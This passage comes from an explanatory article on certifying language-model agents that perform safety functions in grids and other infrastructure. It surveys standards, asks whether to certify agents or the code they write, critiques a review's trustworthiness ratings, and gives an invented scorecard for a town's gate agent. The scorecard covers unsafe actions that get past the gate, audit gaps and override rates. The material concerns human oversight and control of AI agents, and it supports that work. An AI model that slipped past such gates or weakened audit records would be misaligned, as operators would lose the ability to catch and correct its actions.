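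- **Industrial equipment.** ISO and IEC are developing TS 22440, a technical specification on AI in safety functions, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It follows their 2024 technical report.
- **Evaluation in general.** NIST published a first public draft of its TEVV-Athlon framework in 2026 (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). Pan and colleagues list its four stages: state the objectives, build evaluations for the context, apply the measurements, and question the resulting evidence.

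None of these documents seems to offer a settled route to approval for a language-model agent that performs a safety function. Some are general enough to apply to one. The town could already use the four NIST stages, but they do not specify an acceptable failure rate. EASA listed language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at its September 2026 conference, so detailed requirements for them may take some time. For now, it is much easier for a utility to put the safety function in a conventional gate and seek approval for the gate.

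### Certifying an agent or the code it wrote

Suppose an agent writes the program that checks flows for the town's gate. Engineers review the program, test it against the requirements and prove its main properties. The program then stays fixed, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it, as with the Hirsch proof. But if an agent works in the control room, the engineers have to approve plans it has not yet made.

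MathWorks argues that engineers should review, test and trace AI-generated code to the same standards as any other engineering output. They must also be able to reproduce the evidence on demand. The agent need not write identical code twice, as long as the engineers keep the code and can repeat the tests.

The difficult cases lie in between, when engineers rely on part of an agent's work without checking it. EASA proposes that an AI tool used in an aviation organisation may not need qualification (formal approval for its role in development) if people fully and independently verify its output. Under the same proposal, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk when a safety-related activity relies on its output without such verification.

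Suppose an agent confirms that 500 requirements for the gate each have a suitable test, and engineers recheck 50 of them. The other 450 rest on the agent's judgement, so under this principle it would need qualification. Companies are already moving towards using agents for verification. Electronic Design's *Agentic AI Workflows* (2026), contributed by a supplier of development tools, promotes agents with human oversight to speed up automotive software verification. If an agent that does the testing misses a defect, there may be no later check to catch it, whereas testing may still reveal a mistake by an agent that writes code.

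### How complete are today's systems?

An assurance case for an agent would need evidence on all five dimensions of trustworthiness introduced at the start: safety, robustness, transparency, accountability and security. Al-Refai and colleagues found no deployed or applied system strong on more than two or three of them, except for frameworks built for testing agents.

Their published ratings are slightly worse than that summary, since no applied system has more than two strong ratings. Among the 14 works on power systems, only Grid-Agent is rated strong on safety, and only PowerChain has two strong ratings, for robustness and accountability. Security is weak or missing in six of the 14.

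The reviewers used their own judgement to rate each work as strong, partial, or weak/missing, and the key to their table gives no test for telling strong from partial. Some of the strong ratings look generous. *Grid-Agent* describes no N-1 check, and PowerChain's verifier accepts any workflow that runs without errors.

The table also mixes agents with literature reviews, standards, single components and attacks. ControlLoc, a method for hijacking a vehicle's vision system, gets a strong rating for security, presumably because it studies a security problem. A control barrier function gets a weak rating for accountability, although it isn't meant to keep records. The table is therefore a better guide to the topics each work covers than to how far anyone should rely on a system. The town could combine a strong gate with a strong audit log, but it would have to test the two together.

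### A common scorecard

Al-Refai and colleagues propose that every evaluation of an agent include both its success rate and a standard scorecard, similar to the "model cards" developers publish to describe a model's uses and limits. The scorecard would cover the rate of unsafe actions, the severity of violations, robustness to rare events, the usefulness of explanations, the completeness of audit records and how people override the agent.

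They also want levels of autonomy that are based on the consequences of an action and mean the same thing in every field. To compare fields, they would look at how quickly a system must respond, whether engineers can state its limits formally, how much human oversight it gets, how mature its audits are and how exposed its tools and communications are. One set of tests would inject faults and attacks, with separate modules for grids, vehicles, computing centres and networks. Their main argument is that these fields share a problem, because in each of them an agent's interpretation at some point turns into a real action and few systems check that step independently.

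The opposing view is that hazards and deadlines differ too much between fields for a common measure. A vehicle's controller may have milliseconds to correct an error, a grid dispatcher seconds or minutes, and a computing centre hours. One unsafe action in 10,000 might be tolerable for an agent that restarts computing jobs but disastrous for one that steers a car. Al-Refai and colleagues themselves accept that an agent considered trustworthy in one field may not work well in another.

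Graded levels have helped engineers within one industry understand each other's evidence. But after decades of use, level A in aviation and level D in cars still rest on different definitions of risk, so engineers cannot simply substitute one for the other. It therefore seems realistic for industries to share a list of headings and a format for incident records, but not pass marks, at least for now.

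The town could use the common headings and set its own minimum for each. Here are its requirements for letting the agent act after approval. The results are invented, and most come from earlier examples.

| Heading | The town's minimum | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | No severe action gets past the gate in a year | 1 | No |
| Severity of violations | No danger to life in 1,000 simulated repairs | 0 cases | Yes |
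| Rare events | 299 storm repairs without a failure | 120 without a failure | Not yet |
| Explanations | Operators accept no more faulty plans with them than without | 16 of 40 with, 8 of 40 without | No |
| Audit records | At least 99% of consequential actions traceable to an authorisation | 95% | No |
| Human overrides | The operator catches at least 80% of planted errors | 60% | No |

With these results, the agent should go back to only recommending plans, no matter how many repairs it has completed on time. The gate needs a better check on the generator's output, the logging software has to record the missing authorisations, and the explanations need a redesign before operators see them again. A better language model alone would not fix any of these failures.
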